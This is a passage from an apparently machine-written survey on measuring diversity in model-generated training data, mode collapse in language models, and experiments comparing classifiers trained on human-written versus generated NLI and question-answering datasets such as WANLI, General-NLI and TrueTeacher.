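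The *average embedding distance* is meant to measure how much texts differ in meaning. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, and the cosine similarity of two lists is near 1 for texts that mean nearly the same and near 0 for unrelated ones. The distance between two texts is 1 minus this similarity, averaged over all pairs. Suppose the two copies have similarity 1, each has similarity 0.9 to the paraphrase, and the court premise has similarity 0 to the other three texts. The six distances are then 0, 0.1, 0.1, 1, 1 and 1, and their average is 0.53.

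The *Vendi score* turns the same similarities into a count. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, borrowed the idea from ecology, where the exponential of the entropy of the species' shares gives the "effective number" of species. They put the similarities of *n* texts in a matrix *K*, compute the eigenvalues *λ* of *K*/*n*, and define

$$VS = \exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i\log\lambda_i\right)$$

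If the texts fall into groups of identical members with nothing in common between groups, the nonzero eigenvalues are the groups' shares of the texts. For the four premises, the eigenvalues are 0.717, 0.25, 0.033 and 0, and the score is 2.0. The set is so as diverse as two completely unrelated texts, which agrees with a reader's count of one dog walk and one court case.

Average distance does not always reveal such clusters. If every pair among four texts had similarity 0.467, the average distance would again be 0.53, but the Vendi score would be 3.0. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) generalizes the score to a family with an adjustable order. Scores of high order are sensitive mostly to duplicates and those of low order to rare items, so a low order suits a developer worried about missing kinds of text.

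Scores based on embeddings depend on which similarities the embedding model captures. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, had people rate how similar 90 pairs of answers were in meaning and in form, such as length and use of lists. Embedding similarity had a rank correlation of 0.42 with the ratings of meaning, compared with 0.61 for a method that matched the answers sentence by sentence. Embedding similarity had almost no relation to the ratings of form.

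Similarity scores also mean little without human answers to the same prompt for comparison. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang and colleagues, 2025) treated a similarity above 0.8 between answers as a sign that language models converge, and compared it with answers to unrelated prompts, which score about 0.11. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) found that answers to the same prompt have a median similarity of 0.70–0.72 even when they express different ideas, and that 20% to 32% of such pairs exceed 0.8. The pairs in *Artificial Hivemind* exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so there is still some evidence of convergence. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues tried to collect human answers from crowdworkers but dropped the pilot because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

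### How repetitive the output is

In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) sent five very open prompts, such as "Write a story" and "Please tell a story", 1,000 times each to four small models from different developers (OLMo 7B Thinking, GPT-5.4-Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite). Of the 20,000 stories, 51.2% contained the word "lighthouse" and 88.3% contained at least one of eleven words, among them "Elias", "keeper" and "clockmaker". Claude gave 56% of its stories the same title, "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

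In a collection of 272,600 stories that people posted on Reddit, 0.09% mention a lighthouse. Those writers were answering many different prompts, so comparing their stories with the models' overstates the difference. The comparison between models is more reliable. The name "Elias" dominated Gemini's stories, "Mara" GPT's and "Elara" OLMo's, but lighthouses were common in all four models' stories. A developer who combined stories from these models would get more varied names but much the same setting.

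Qiu and colleagues found something similar with more ordinary requests. They collected at least 30 answers from each of 18 models to each of 279 open-ended questions and compared them on 25 measures of content, wording, grammar, structure and style. For each measure, they computed the average distance between two answers from the same model, from different models, and from random pairs drawn across all questions and models. The distances between embeddings, which represent meaning, were 0.101, 0.176 and 0.895, so switching models changed the meaning of an answer only slightly more than asking the same model again. Wording differed much more between models, and the phrases that open and close an answer differed most.

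One study compared releases from five model families between 2024 and 2026. On most measures, answers from the same model became more alike, while differences between models grew on 14 of the 21 measures that changed significantly. If these trends continue, examples from a single new generator will be more repetitive than examples from an old one, and mixing generators will add more variety than it used to, although mostly in wording and style. The study included no human answers, so it doesn't measure how much any model's answers differ from people's.

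*LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (Tan, Nam and colleagues, 2026) compares human and model text on two tasks that resemble producing training data. The human text was 1,477 maths problems from a school curriculum and 3,021 comments that 61 teachers had written on student essays. The researchers gave six models either a summary of the teaching unit and asked for one problem, or the assignment and essay and asked for a set of comments. They discarded unusable text from both people and models, and matched sample sizes within each unit or assignment.

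| | Human | Six models, prompted directly |
|---|---|---|
| Maths problems: Self-BLEU | 0.39 | 0.68–0.93 |
| Maths problems: embedding similarity | 0.35 | 0.49–0.74 |
| Maths problems that ask for a computation | 49% | 81% on average |
| Essay comments: Self-BLEU | 0.27 | 0.39–0.54 |
| Essay comments: embedding similarity | 0.25 | 0.31–0.37 |
| Essay comments that ask for a mechanical fix | 48% | 73% on average |

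Models overproduced whatever was most common in the human material. Computation problems make up 49% of the human maths problems and 81% of the generated ones, so all other types together are 2.7 times as common in the human set. Problems that ask a student to find the flaw in someone's reasoning, or to match equations to graphs, each made up less than 1% of the generated set. A classifier trained on that set to sort maths problems by type would have almost no examples of either.

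### Where mode collapse comes from

*Mode collapse* is a language model's tendency to produce a few typical outputs far more often than people do. Unlike model collapse, it can occur in a single model. Researchers have proposed causes at every stage from pre-training to sampling.

Some of the narrowing is present before any instruction training. In *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, Wu and Farnia (2026) gave three families of open models the first three to five tokens (words or pieces of words) of passages from their own training text, and compared the models' continuations with the real ones. Their measure, which is related to the Vendi score, counts the effective number of continuations beyond what the openings explain. For OLMo, it was 339 in the training text and 297 in the model's output, even when the model sampled from its full distribution. The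 gap for the two older families, Pythia and GPT-Neo, was about 8%. The continuations were only two to four tokens long, so the result may not carry over to whole documents.

The particular answers that models converge on also seem to be present before instruction training. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) asked models that had received no instruction training to complete a metaphor for time. The answers varied when the prompt was given alone, but when it was preceded by "Sure! Happy to help.", 87% of the metaphors from Llama 3.1 8B compared time to a river, and 85% of those from OLMo 3 compared it to a thief.

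They then fine-tuned the Llama model on about a thousand instruction examples, adding one metaphor per topic. If the metaphor was already the one the model used most, its share rose to between 48% and 92%, depending on the topic. A metaphor the model would never otherwise have used, such as time as a sandwich, didn't appear in its output until the training data contained five to seven copies.

These metaphor counts are better evidence than the other half of the study, which reports that answers to most open-ended questions have an average similarity above 0.7 after the first stage of instruction training. Schaeffer and colleagues measured a similarity of about 0.7 even between different ideas, using the same embedding model.

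*Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* (2026) provides further support. The output that one model family favoured after pre-training predicted which output a different family would collapse to after its own training. But frequency in the training text does not fully explain the pattern. Hamilton and Mimno found the name "Elara" about once per million words in OLMo's pre-training text, compared with thousands of times in its stories.

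Later training amplifies the tendency by an amount that depends on the data. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared 13 versions of OLMo 3 on 15 tasks, with 16 outputs per prompt. The reasoning version first trained on 2.3 million examples written by two other language models, which cut the average embedding distance by 62%. The general-purpose version started from this narrowed model and regained some variety by training on a broader set of examples, but remained 38% below the pre-trained model. It then lost another 23 points in preference training, where a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The two versions ended at 38% and 34% of the original diversity. Models that skipped both stages and went directly to reinforcement learning kept 93%.

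In that study, the variety of wording in story writing rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while the embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20, so a developer who checks only n-grams could conclude that the generator had become more diverse. Some of the lost variety had come from wrong answers. When the researchers counted only correct answers, 38% of the drop in variety remained on one set of programming tasks and 83% remained on an instruction-following test.

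Preference training can narrow output even if every judgement in its data is reasonable. In its standard form, the ideal result is

$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where π_ref is the model before preference training, *r* is the reward for output *y*, and *β* sets how strongly training holds the model to its starting point. If a model uses the river metaphor half the time, and the reward for it is higher than for the alternatives by one unit, then with *β* = 0.5 its share rises from 50% to 88%. Raters do seem to give typical answers such an advantage. Zhang and colleagues, in work from 2025, found that annotators favoured answers that a pre-trained model considers more likely, even among equally correct ones.

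OLMo's training data are consistent with this. Hamilton and Mimno found at least one of their eleven words in 3.0% of the stories used for fine-tuning, 8.0% of those in the preference data and 10.9% of those used in reinforcement learning, or 3,053 of 78,958 stories in total. They speculate that so few stories could produce such uniform output because training steers models away from the adult content and copyrighted characters in many of the others.

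Studies disagree about which training stage reduces diversity most. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which fine-tuning preserved diversity but preference training removed it, until the answers to 40–79% of the questions in a standard test all had the same meaning. The results for OLMo suggest that which stage matters most depends on the examples each developer uses.

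The usual sampling setting explains less of the lost diversity than the model's own probabilities do. In Wu and Farnia's test, always choosing OLMo's most likely next token cut the effective number of continuations by 35%. *Nucleus sampling*, the common setting that drops unlikely tokens, cut it by 15%, only three points more than the 12% cut from unrestricted sampling. Using a larger model may not help either. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) reports that larger models can be less diverse than smaller ones.

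### Fine-tuning as a remedy, and the opposite fault

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, tested whether mode collapse is built into language models, in which case more human data would not remove it. They used the *collision probability*, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match. The collision ratio *R* is the model's collision probability divided by the human one, so a value above 1 means mode collapse.

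If people split evenly between two answers, their collision probability is 0.5. If a model gives one of those answers 90% of the time and the other 10%, its collision probability is 0.82, so *R* is 1.64. If instead 90% of people agree and the model splits evenly, *R* is 0.61 and the model is *over-dispersed*.

Their analysis explains why either can happen. Averaged over repeated training runs,

$$E[R]=1+\frac{\text{variance}+\lVert b\rVert^2+2\,p\cdot b}{C(p)}$$

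where *p* is the human distribution of answers, *C*(*p*) its collision probability, and *b* the model's average error on each answer. Variance between runs and the squared error can only push *R* up. The last term is negative when the model gives too little probability to the answers people give most. In the over-dispersed example, *b* is −0.4 for the common answer and +0.4 for the rare one, so the squared error is 0.32 and the last term is −0.64. They also prove that the gap between the two collision probabilities is at most the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly the model predicts human answers. A model that fits well enough must therefore have nearly the right diversity.

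The experimental results are consistent with the proof. Four models with 2 to 4 billion parameters answered questions from three large opinion surveys as members of a given demographic group. Before fine-tuning, three of them had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After fine-tuning on more than about 3,000 human answers, all four came within 10% of 1 on every survey. Fine-tuning on fewer answers could move the ratio away from 1. The fourth model started nearest to 1 but rose to 2.2 on one survey before falling again. On programming problems, the models' ratios started both below and above the human level, from 0.74 to 1.64, and all moved closer to 1.

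Tan and colleagues had less success. They fine-tuned two small models on the human maths problems from half of the units and tested them on the rest. Computation and construction problems still made up 96% of the output. The two results are compatible, because Tan and colleagues had several hundred problems to train on and new units are a harder test. A developer with 3,000 human examples to correct the generator could also train the classifier on them directly, so the correction is worthwhile only if the generator then supplies something those examples lack.

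Over-dispersion is probably less harmful in training data than collapse. In the two-answer examples, the collapsed model gives one answer 10% of the time where people give it 50% of the time, a density ratio of 0.5/0.1 = 5. The highest ratio for the over-dispersed model is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. The extra variety does harm if it consists of wrong or mislabelled examples, and none of these measures detects such errors.

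### Diversity scores and what a classifier learns

Asking for variety can make generated text look as varied as human text without adding much of the content it lacks. When Tan and colleagues asked for 20 different maths problems at a time, the embedding similarity of Gemini 3.5 Flash's problems fell to 0.34, matching that of the human problems. Yet across the models, computation still accounted for 64% of problems, and the most neglected types were hardly more common than before. Much of the new variety in the stronger models' problems came from changing numbers and names. A classifier needs the missing types if its labels require it to recognize faulty reasoning, but not if they only identify a problem's topic.

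None of the four measures uses labels. If a generator writes 10,000 NLI pairs on hundreds of subjects and puts "not" in every contradiction, the set gets a high Vendi score, but a classifier trained on it learns a shortcut.

A dataset can also score low on diversity and still be useful. An embedding model may place two sentences close together if they differ only in who paid whom, so a dataset of such sentences would get a low score. But a classifier needs that contrast to learn to stop relying on word overlap, and the HANS-like pairs that reduced BERT's failures were very uniform because they came from templates. A developer who filters generated data for diversity could discard such pairs as near-duplicates.

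## Experiments that swap one whole training set for another

Diversity scores describe a generated dataset but don't show what a classifier learns from it. The simplest way to find out is to train the same network once on a human-written dataset and once on a generated one, then compare the two classifiers on test sets from other sources. Two NLI studies, WANLI (2022) and General-NLI (2024), did this on a large scale, and in both the classifier trained on generated data was more robust. Their generators are now several model generations old, and the datasets in each comparison differed in much more than who wrote the text.

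### WANLI: imitating ambiguous examples

Liu and colleagues wanted to keep crowdworkers' judgement but avoid their writing habits, so they had GPT-3 write the sentence pairs and people label them. They started with MNLI and a RoBERTa-large classifier trained on it.

They drew a data map of MNLI and took the most ambiguous quarter of its pairs as seeds, leaving out the telephone transcripts because imitations of those needed too much repair. For each seed, they found the four pairs with the same label whose internal representations in the classifier were closest to the seed's. Such neighbours tend to need the same reasoning even when their topics differ. One seed has a premise about a "5 percent probability that each part will be defect free" and a hypothesis about a 95 percent chance of a defect, so solving it depends on noticing that the two percentages add up to 100.

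The researchers then gave the group of five, with the seed last, to Curie, the second-largest version of GPT-3, which wrote five new pairs. From the defect group it produced the premise "1 percent of the seats were vacant" and the hypothesis "99 percent of the seats were occupied". The model only had to continue a pattern, which it could do without being able to solve NLI problems reliably.

They wanted to keep only the new pairs that were ambiguous for the classifier. Since a data map covers only labelled training examples, they instead ran each new pair through the copies of the classifier saved after each epoch. For every possible label *y*, they computed the standard deviation of its probability across epochs, and they took the largest as the pair's *estimated maximum variability*:

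$$\sigma_i=\max_{y}\ \operatorname{std}_{e}\big(p_{\theta^{(e)}}(y\mid x_i)\big)$$

Suppose that over three epochs the probability of entailment is 0.8, 0.2 and 0.5, that of neutral is 0.1, 0.5 and 0.3, and that of contradiction is 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2. The standard deviations are 0.24, 0.16 and 0.08, so the pair's score is 0.24, the largest of the three. If a person later labels the pair a contradiction, its variability on an ordinary data map would be only 0.08 and its confidence 0.2, which is closer to the hard-to-learn region than the ambiguous one. The filter can therefore admit some hard pairs, although the researchers found that the score and ordinary variability were highly correlated. They kept the higher-scoring half of the pairs, with equal numbers for each label GPT-3 had tried to produce.

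Two crowdworkers then reviewed each of 118,724 pairs. They could label a pair, revise it lightly or discard it. The researchers kept revisions to a minimum because, in pilot runs, workers with more freedom had reintroduced the familiar artifacts. Workers revised only 3.5% of the pairs. If the two workers chose different labels for an unrevised pair, the researchers picked one at random. The final dataset has 107,885 pairs, of which 102,885 are for training.

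The review corrected many labels. About 39,600 of the reviewed pairs were supposed to be contradictions, but only about 16,100 pairs in the final dataset have that label. Even if every discarded pair had been an intended contradiction, the workers must have given at least 12,600 pairs a different label from the intended one. The researchers suspect that GPT-3 had trouble writing contradictions because it was trained mostly on coherent text.

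Liu and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on several training sets and measured accuracy on eight test sets made independently of MNLI and WANLI. The table shows results for MNLI alone, WANLI alone, two ways of combining them, and one comparison with Z-Aug, an earlier dataset of generated examples that imitate existing NLI data, with pairs containing spurious cues filtered out.

| Test set | MNLI (393K) | MNLI + Z-Aug (754K) | MNLI + WANLI (496K) | MNLI, part replaced by WANLI (393K) | WANLI (103K) |
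|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostics (hand-picked linguistic phenomena) | 68.47 | 66.39 | 71.64 | 71.01 | 72.73 |
| HANS (word overlap) | 78.08 | 80.52 | 82.00 | 83.10 | 89.28 |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 52.69 | 57.72 | 68.40 | 77.00 | 81.40 |
| Winograd NLI (pronoun puzzles) | 56.09 | 55.52 | 60.05 | 61.89 | 67.28 |
| NQ-NLI (answers rewritten as statements) | 62.34 | 62.30 | 63.21 | 62.94 | 64.18 |
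| ANLI (adversarial) | 32.37 | 33.37 | 36.78 | 36.46 | 41.12 |
| FEVER-NLI (claims checked against Wikipedia) | 68.29 | 68.73 | 70.79 | 71.14 | 70.13 |
| BIG-Bench (four entailment tasks) | 64.68 | 66.12 | 70.81 | 76.17 | 85.19 |

A classifier trained only on WANLI beat one trained on MNLI on every test set, with about a quarter as many training pairs. The gains ranged from under 2 points on NQ-NLI and FEVER-NLI to 29 on QNLI, where the classifier trained on MNLI did little better than chance. Training on 943,000 human-written pairs from MNLI, SNLI and ANLI gave better results than WANLI only on ANLI and FEVER-NLI.

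Adding MNLI to WANLI made the classifier worse on seven of the eight test sets. On HANS, QNLI and BIG-Bench, accuracy rose with each increase in WANLI's share of the training data, from 0% to 21%, 26% and 100%, although the last three training sets contained the same 103,000 WANLI pairs. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the many easy pairs in MNLI. In the Z-Aug column, 361,000 generated pairs that resemble existing data changed accuracy by 2.5 points or less on seven of the eight sets, which is evidence against the idea that any generated text helps.

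The published table doesn't give the spread between runs, and HANS scores in particular can vary widely between identical runs. A consistent gain on eight test sets is unlikely to be luck, but the size of any one gain is uncertain. Adding WANLI to ANLI's training set also raised accuracy, from 55.2% to 56.6% on ANLI's own test set and from 80.6% to 88.6% on HANS.

### General-NLI: covering more kinds of text

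NLI classifiers are used to check whether a summary or a chatbot's answer agrees with its source. The source may be a product review, a contract or a Reddit thread, but MNLI's training pairs come from five genres. In *A Synthetic Data Approach for Domain Generalization of NLI Models*, Hosseini, Petrov and colleagues (2024) tried to fix this by generating a dataset that covers many kinds of text, without selecting for difficulty.

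The researchers gave FLAN-PaLM 2 L, a Google model, 18 sample texts from eight domains and asked for new domain names with matching texts. The model kept producing the same few domains, such as certain types of forum, so they read about 1,000 outputs and chose 38 domains by hand. The model then wrote premises in each domain, some short (21 words on average) and some a paragraph long (60 words).

FLAN-PaLM, a larger model with 540 billion parameters, wrote a hypothesis and a label for each premise. Simple prompting gave poor pairs, so the researchers first adapted the model to MNLI's human-written training set by *prompt-tuning*. This method learns a small set of extra input vectors, here 100, and leaves the model's own weights unchanged. The researchers also fine-tuned a model with 3 billion parameters for the same job, but it often copied part of the premise to make an entailment or inserted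 a negation to make a contradiction. The same shortcuts weaken human-written data.

The result was 684,929 pairs, with roughly a third for each label. Nobody checked the labels before training, but three of the researchers labelled a sample of 500 pairs. At least two of them agreed on 490, and the model's label matched the majority on 80% of those. It matched on 90% of the 344 pairs where all three agreed, which implies 59% on the rest. Many of the mismatches may therefore come from ambiguous pairs rather than clear errors. Liu and colleagues had found the same kind of disagreement in WANLI, where workers differed over whether a city being rebuilt beautifully after a disaster shows that the disaster "made the city better".

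The main test was TRUE, a collection of 11 datasets in which people judged whether a text is consistent with its source. It covers summaries, dialogue, fact-checking and paraphrases. The measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the percentage chance that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen consistent text above a randomly chosen inconsistent one, so random guessing gives 50. The researchers trained three sizes of T5, a Google language model, on each training set.

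| Training set | T5 small (60M parameters) | T5 large (770M) | T5 XXL (11B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (392K pairs) | 63.48 | 77.84 | 82.79 |
| ANLI (162K) | 51.77 | 81.46 | 82.98 |
| WANLI (102K) | 65.21 | 79.72 | 83.72 |
| MNLI + ANLI + WANLI | 65.33 | 82.20 | 85.69 |
| General-NLI (671K) | 72.06 | 84.72 | 85.75 |

General-NLI was the best single training set at every classifier size, but its lead over the next best fell from 6.9 points for the smallest classifier to 2.0 for the largest, which has 11 billion parameters. Its lead over the three older datasets combined, which together are nearly as large as General-NLI, fell from 6.7 points to 0.06, so the largest classifier did practically no better with the generated dataset than with the pooled ones. The pool included WANLI, so it wasn't purely human-written.

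With T5 XXL, General-NLI was the best single training set on seven of the 11 tasks, including all five on summaries, but WANLI beat it by 7.5 points on one dialogue dataset and 3.8 on another. A small classifier trained on ANLI, which people wrote to fool models, was barely better than random guessing. Very hard examples may be of little use to a classifier that hasn't yet learned the easy ones, as Swayamdipta and colleagues found when they trained on only the most ambiguous puzzles.

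On ANLI's own test, T5 XXL reached 73.4% accuracy after training on ANLI's human-written adversarial pairs, 60.0% after training on WANLI and 57.9% after training on General-NLI. The order was the same for the smaller classifiers. This comparison favours ANLI, because its training and test pairs come from the same process. Still, the classifier learned things from ANLI's 162,000 pairs that it didn't learn from General-NLI's 671,000, which cover most everyday kinds of text. Adding General-NLI to the ANLI training data changed the ANLI score by less than half a point for T5 large and XXL, and lowered it by 10 points for T5 small.

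### What changed besides the author

Each study replaced one dataset with another that differed from it in several ways at once.

| | MNLI | WANLI | General-NLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training pairs | 393K | 103K | 671K |
| Who wrote the hypotheses | people | GPT-3, with a few human revisions | FLAN-PaLM |
| Who decided the labels | people | people | FLAN-PaLM |
| Range of text | five genres | imitations of MNLI | 38 domains, two lengths |
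| Selection for difficulty | none | at the seed and filter stages | none |
| Contradictions | about 33% | 15% | 31% |

Training set size is the easiest factor to rule out. Models trained on WANLI did better than those trained on MNLI, even though WANLI has fewer pairs, and Hosseini and colleagues found that cutting General-NLI to MNLI's size made almost no difference. Accuracy usually levelled off at about 300,000 pairs.

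These experiments don't separate the effects of the other factors. To measure the effect of difficulty, Liu and colleagues would have had to run their pipeline from randomly chosen seeds and without the variability filter. They say that variants of the pipeline were too expensive because each needs its own large set of human labels. To measure the effect of coverage, Hosseini and colleagues would have had to use the same generators to write pairs in only MNLI's five genres. Neither study trained classifiers on the same pairs with human labels in one run and model labels in another.

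The results for WANLI and General-NLI can be partly compared because they use the same T5 classifiers. Training on WANLI gave better results on ANLI at every classifier size, although WANLI has less than a sixth as many pairs, while training on General-NLI gave better results on TRUE. Difficult examples may help on adversarial tests while broad coverage helps on varied ones. It may also be that WANLI's human labels matter most where the reasoning is difficult. The data can't show which explanation is right.

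Both datasets also depend on MNLI. WANLI's pairs imitate MNLI pairs, and a classifier trained on MNLI selected them. The model that wrote General-NLI's hypotheses was adapted to MNLI's human examples and had already learned NLI during instruction training. Both results therefore come from extending a large human-labelled dataset, and a developer without one can't expect the same gains. Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge that they tried only one seed dataset.

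### TrueTeacher: separating text from labels

Hosseini and colleagues also trained T5 XXL on the dataset from *TrueTeacher* (Gekhman, Herzig and colleagues, 2023), which was generated specifically for checking summaries. The resulting model had an average AUC of 88.06 on TRUE, compared with 85.75 when trained on Hosseini and colleagues' own dataset. Earlier methods had produced false summaries by altering human-written ones, for instance by swapping names. Gekhman and colleagues instead had T5 models of five sizes summarize news articles and used the mistakes those models made. FLAN-PaLM 540B then labelled each summary as consistent or inconsistent with its article. It labelled 68% of the smallest model's summaries inconsistent, compared with 14% of the largest model's. Expert reviewers agreed with 89% of the labels in a sample of 100.

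The dataset has 1.4 million examples. On TRUE's five summary datasets, a T5 with 11 billion parameters scored 82.7 after training on ANLI and 87.8 after training on ANLI and the new data. The much larger model that labelled the data scored 84.9. The T5 had the advantage of being trained on more than a million examples of this one task.

The TrueTeacher paper compared its recipe with four older ones, limiting each to 100,000 examples based on CNN and Daily Mail articles. The in-domain test used summaries of articles from those outlets, and the out-of-domain test used summaries from XSum, a separate news dataset. Adding examples from Falsesum, the strongest older recipe in-domain, to ANLI raised the in-domain AUC from 81.1 to 87.8 but lowered the out-of-domain AUC from 85.0 to 75.4. Adding TrueTeacher's examples raised them to 87.9 and 86.0, and no other recipe improved on ANLI alone out-of-domain.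 The out-of-domain test favoured TrueTeacher somewhat, because the T5 models that wrote its summaries had learned to summarize from XSum, so the style of the test summaries was probably less out-of-distribution than the articles.

Their ablation changed one factor at a time, unlike the comparisons in the WANLI and General-NLI studies. It started with Falsesum's data, which combines altered human summaries with less accurate labels.

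| Summaries | Labels | AUC, T5 11B | AUC, T5 base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered human summaries | Falsesum's | 80.8 | 73.5 |
| Altered human summaries | FLAN-PaLM's | 85.3 | 78.9 |
| Written by T5 models | degraded to Falsesum's accuracy | 85.5 | 79.1 |
| Written by T5 models | FLAN-PaLM's | 86.4 | 81.9 |

Better labels and more realistic text helped by similar amounts, 4.5 and 4.7 points for the larger classifier. Together they gave 5.6 points, much less than the sum, so improving either one gave most of the benefit. Having FLAN-PaLM verify its own labels and dropping the doubtful ones raised label accuracy but didn't improve the trained classifier.

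Later studies have also varied only the labels. *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk* (2025) trained RoBERTa on the same texts with either human labels or labels from a language model. On e-commerce texts, accuracy was 96.3% with human labels, 92.7% with labels from a 7-billion-parameter model and 66.1% with labels from a 3-billion-parameter model. The labelling model and the classifier both did badly on the rarer classes, which suggests that the classifier learned consistent mistakes that more data can't average out.

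A stronger labelling process can be more accurate than individual people. For *Med-V1* (2026), researchers kept labels for generated biomedical claims only if models reached a consensus. The paper reports that in a sample of 100, these labels were more accurate than single human annotators, judged against the annotators' own consensus. The researchers drew the sample after filtering, so it doesn't show how many difficult claims the filter removed or whether a classifier needed them.

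### Writing examples for a named domain

General-NLI covers many domains in the hope that some will resemble the test data. If a developer knows the target domain, the generator can produce examples for it directly. *Distilling Robustness into Natural Language Inference Models with Domain-Targeted Augmentation* (Stacey and Rei, 2023) tested this by training on SNLI's photo captions and testing on MNLI's genres. The prompts to GPT-3 gave a short description, such as a request for a sentence from a popular magazine article, and included no MNLI examples. GPT-3 generated 47,955 pairs for four genres, for about $100.

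Training on the pairs with GPT-3's intended labels lowered the accuracy of TinyBERT, a 4.4-million-parameter classifier, from 54.2% to 45.6% on the target half of MNLI's development data. Accuracy on SNLI hardly changed, so a developer who tested only on in-distribution data would have missed the drop.

The researchers therefore discarded the labels and used *knowledge distillation*, in which a small student network learns to reproduce the probabilities of a larger teacher, here a BERT classifier fine-tuned on SNLI. The teacher might give a generated pair probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the student minimizes the squared difference from them. Distillation on SNLI alone gave 55.8% on the target half, and adding the generated pairs raised this to 57.2%.

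On the other half of MNLI, which covers five genres that GPT-3 generated no text for, accuracy rose from 57.7% to 59.9%, a larger gain than on the target half. The benefit apparently came more from seeing text other than photo captions than from matching particular genres. Gains were smaller for stronger classifiers, as with General-NLI. When teacher and student were both DeBERTa, an encoder that already scored about 85%, the generated pairs added about 0.4 points on each half. Stacey and Rei compared the generated pairs with no extra text, so an equal number of unlabelled human-written sentence pairs might have helped as much.

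Generated pairs also did little for examples that contradict a shortcut. On SNLI-hard, a subset of SNLI on which hypothesis-only shortcuts fail, they gained TinyBERT 0.2 points. Repeating the human examples that the student got wrong gained 5.9 points without any new text. For HANS, the researchers had GPT-3 write 4,695 pairs with high word overlap and repeated each ten times. HANS accuracy rose to 65.1%, from 61.8% with ordinary distillation, but repeating misclassified human examples gave 65.9%. Both methods used several networks at once, while ordinary distillation used one teacher, so some of each gain may come from the extra networks.

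### Question answering under distribution shift

In question answering, replacing all the human-written training data with generated data failed, but mixing the two succeeded. Ghosh Chowdhury and Chadha (2023), in *Generative Data Augmentation using LLMs improves Distributional Robustness in Question Answering*, used SQuAD, a dataset of questions whose answers are phrases in Wikipedia paragraphs. They had GPT-3.5 write new paragraphs answering existing SQuAD questions, and a smaller model write new questions and answers about those paragraphs. They then trained RoBERTa on equal amounts of human and generated data and measured F1, the overlap between the predicted and correct answers.

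| Test set | Human data | Generated data | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (in-distribution) | 90.4 | 79.5 | 92.7 |
| New Wikipedia articles | 89.4 | 80.1 | 91.1 |
| New York Times | 86.4 | 76.5 | 88.9 |
| Amazon reviews | 79.9 | 72.4 | 80.3 |
| Reddit | 80.1 | 72.7 | 81.7 |

Ghosh Chowdhury and Chadha count the model trained on generated data as more robust because its accuracy fell less from SQuAD to the other test sets. On Reddit it fell 6.8 points, compared with 10.3 for the model trained on human data. But a smaller drop is useful only if the starting accuracy is comparable, and this model was worse on every test set, so a developer would have no reason to choose it.

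The mixture of human and generated data did best on every test set, beating human data alone by 0.4 to 2.5 points. It was also twice the size of the human set, but doubling the generated part again barely changed the results. The researchers' best control added real Wikipedia paragraphs with generated questions. F1 rose on SQuAD but fell on the New York Times, Amazon and Reddit sets, so GPT-3.5's text appears to have helped in a way that more Wikipedia text didn't. The New York Times result is doubtful, because the share of exactly correct answers rose by 2 points while F1 fell by 7.

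### Swaps with newer generators

In the closest recent counterpart to a complete swap, models trained on human data did much better than models trained on generated data. Lago and colleagues, whose sentiment results are described earlier, had open models from 2024 and 2025, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, generate equal-sized replacements for three other human datasets. On classifying emotions in tweets, models scored 26–41 with generated data and 59 with human data on a measure of overlap between predicted and correct labels. On tagging words with their parts of speech, accuracy on an out-of-distribution test set was 75–87% with generated data and 94% with human data. On identifying grammatical dependencies between words, where the generators often failed to write valid structures, accuracy was 9–28% with generated data and 92% with human data.

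These results are compatible with WANLI's. Lago and colleagues used small generators and no human review of the labels, and their out-of-distribution tests were fairly close to the human training data, such as Yelp reviews for a classifier trained on film reviews. The WANLI and General-NLI studies tested classifiers on data that differed from MNLI in format, length and purpose. Generated data can help more when the available human data is less like the test data. Gains are also possible on moderately different text when the generator is larger and the training set includes human examples. In Stacey and colleagues' fixed-budget experiments, generated pairs added 2.6 to 3.7 points on standard out-of-distribution sets but mostly didn't help on harder ones.

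The amount of human data available also affects the comparison. In *Better as Generators Than Classifiers*, Pecher, Cegin and colleagues (2026) used Llama-3 70B, a 2024 model, to generate examples in 11 languages for sentiment, topic, intent and sarcasm classification. The model saw ten human examples and wrote 200 per label. Generated examples were about as useful as human-labelled ones when there were very few of either. As the numbers grew, the benefit of generated data soon levelled off while human data kept helping, which the researchers attribute to the generated data being less diverse.

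Small classifiers trained on this data often beat Llama-3, by 13 points on average in low-resource languages such as Welsh and Telugu and by 5–6 in English and German. Part of that advantage may arise because Llama-3 was given ten human examples when generating the data but none when classifying. On sentiment in English and German, the fine-tuned classifier was 5 points worse than Llama-3.

In fact-checking, researchers have moved towards smaller generated datasets designed for the task, often combined with selected human examples. *MiniCheck* (2024) trained its main classifiers on 14,000 generated examples and 21,000 pairs from ANLI that had fooled earlier models, and found that adding more of ANLI didn't help. *FactCG* (2025) compared existing training data with claims that language models make, and found the training claims too simple. It generated claims that require combining several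 facts from a document, without using a language model to label them. Its classifier had the best results on a standard fact-checking benchmark among trained models with under a billion parameters.

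## Experiments that replace human examples with generated ones step by step

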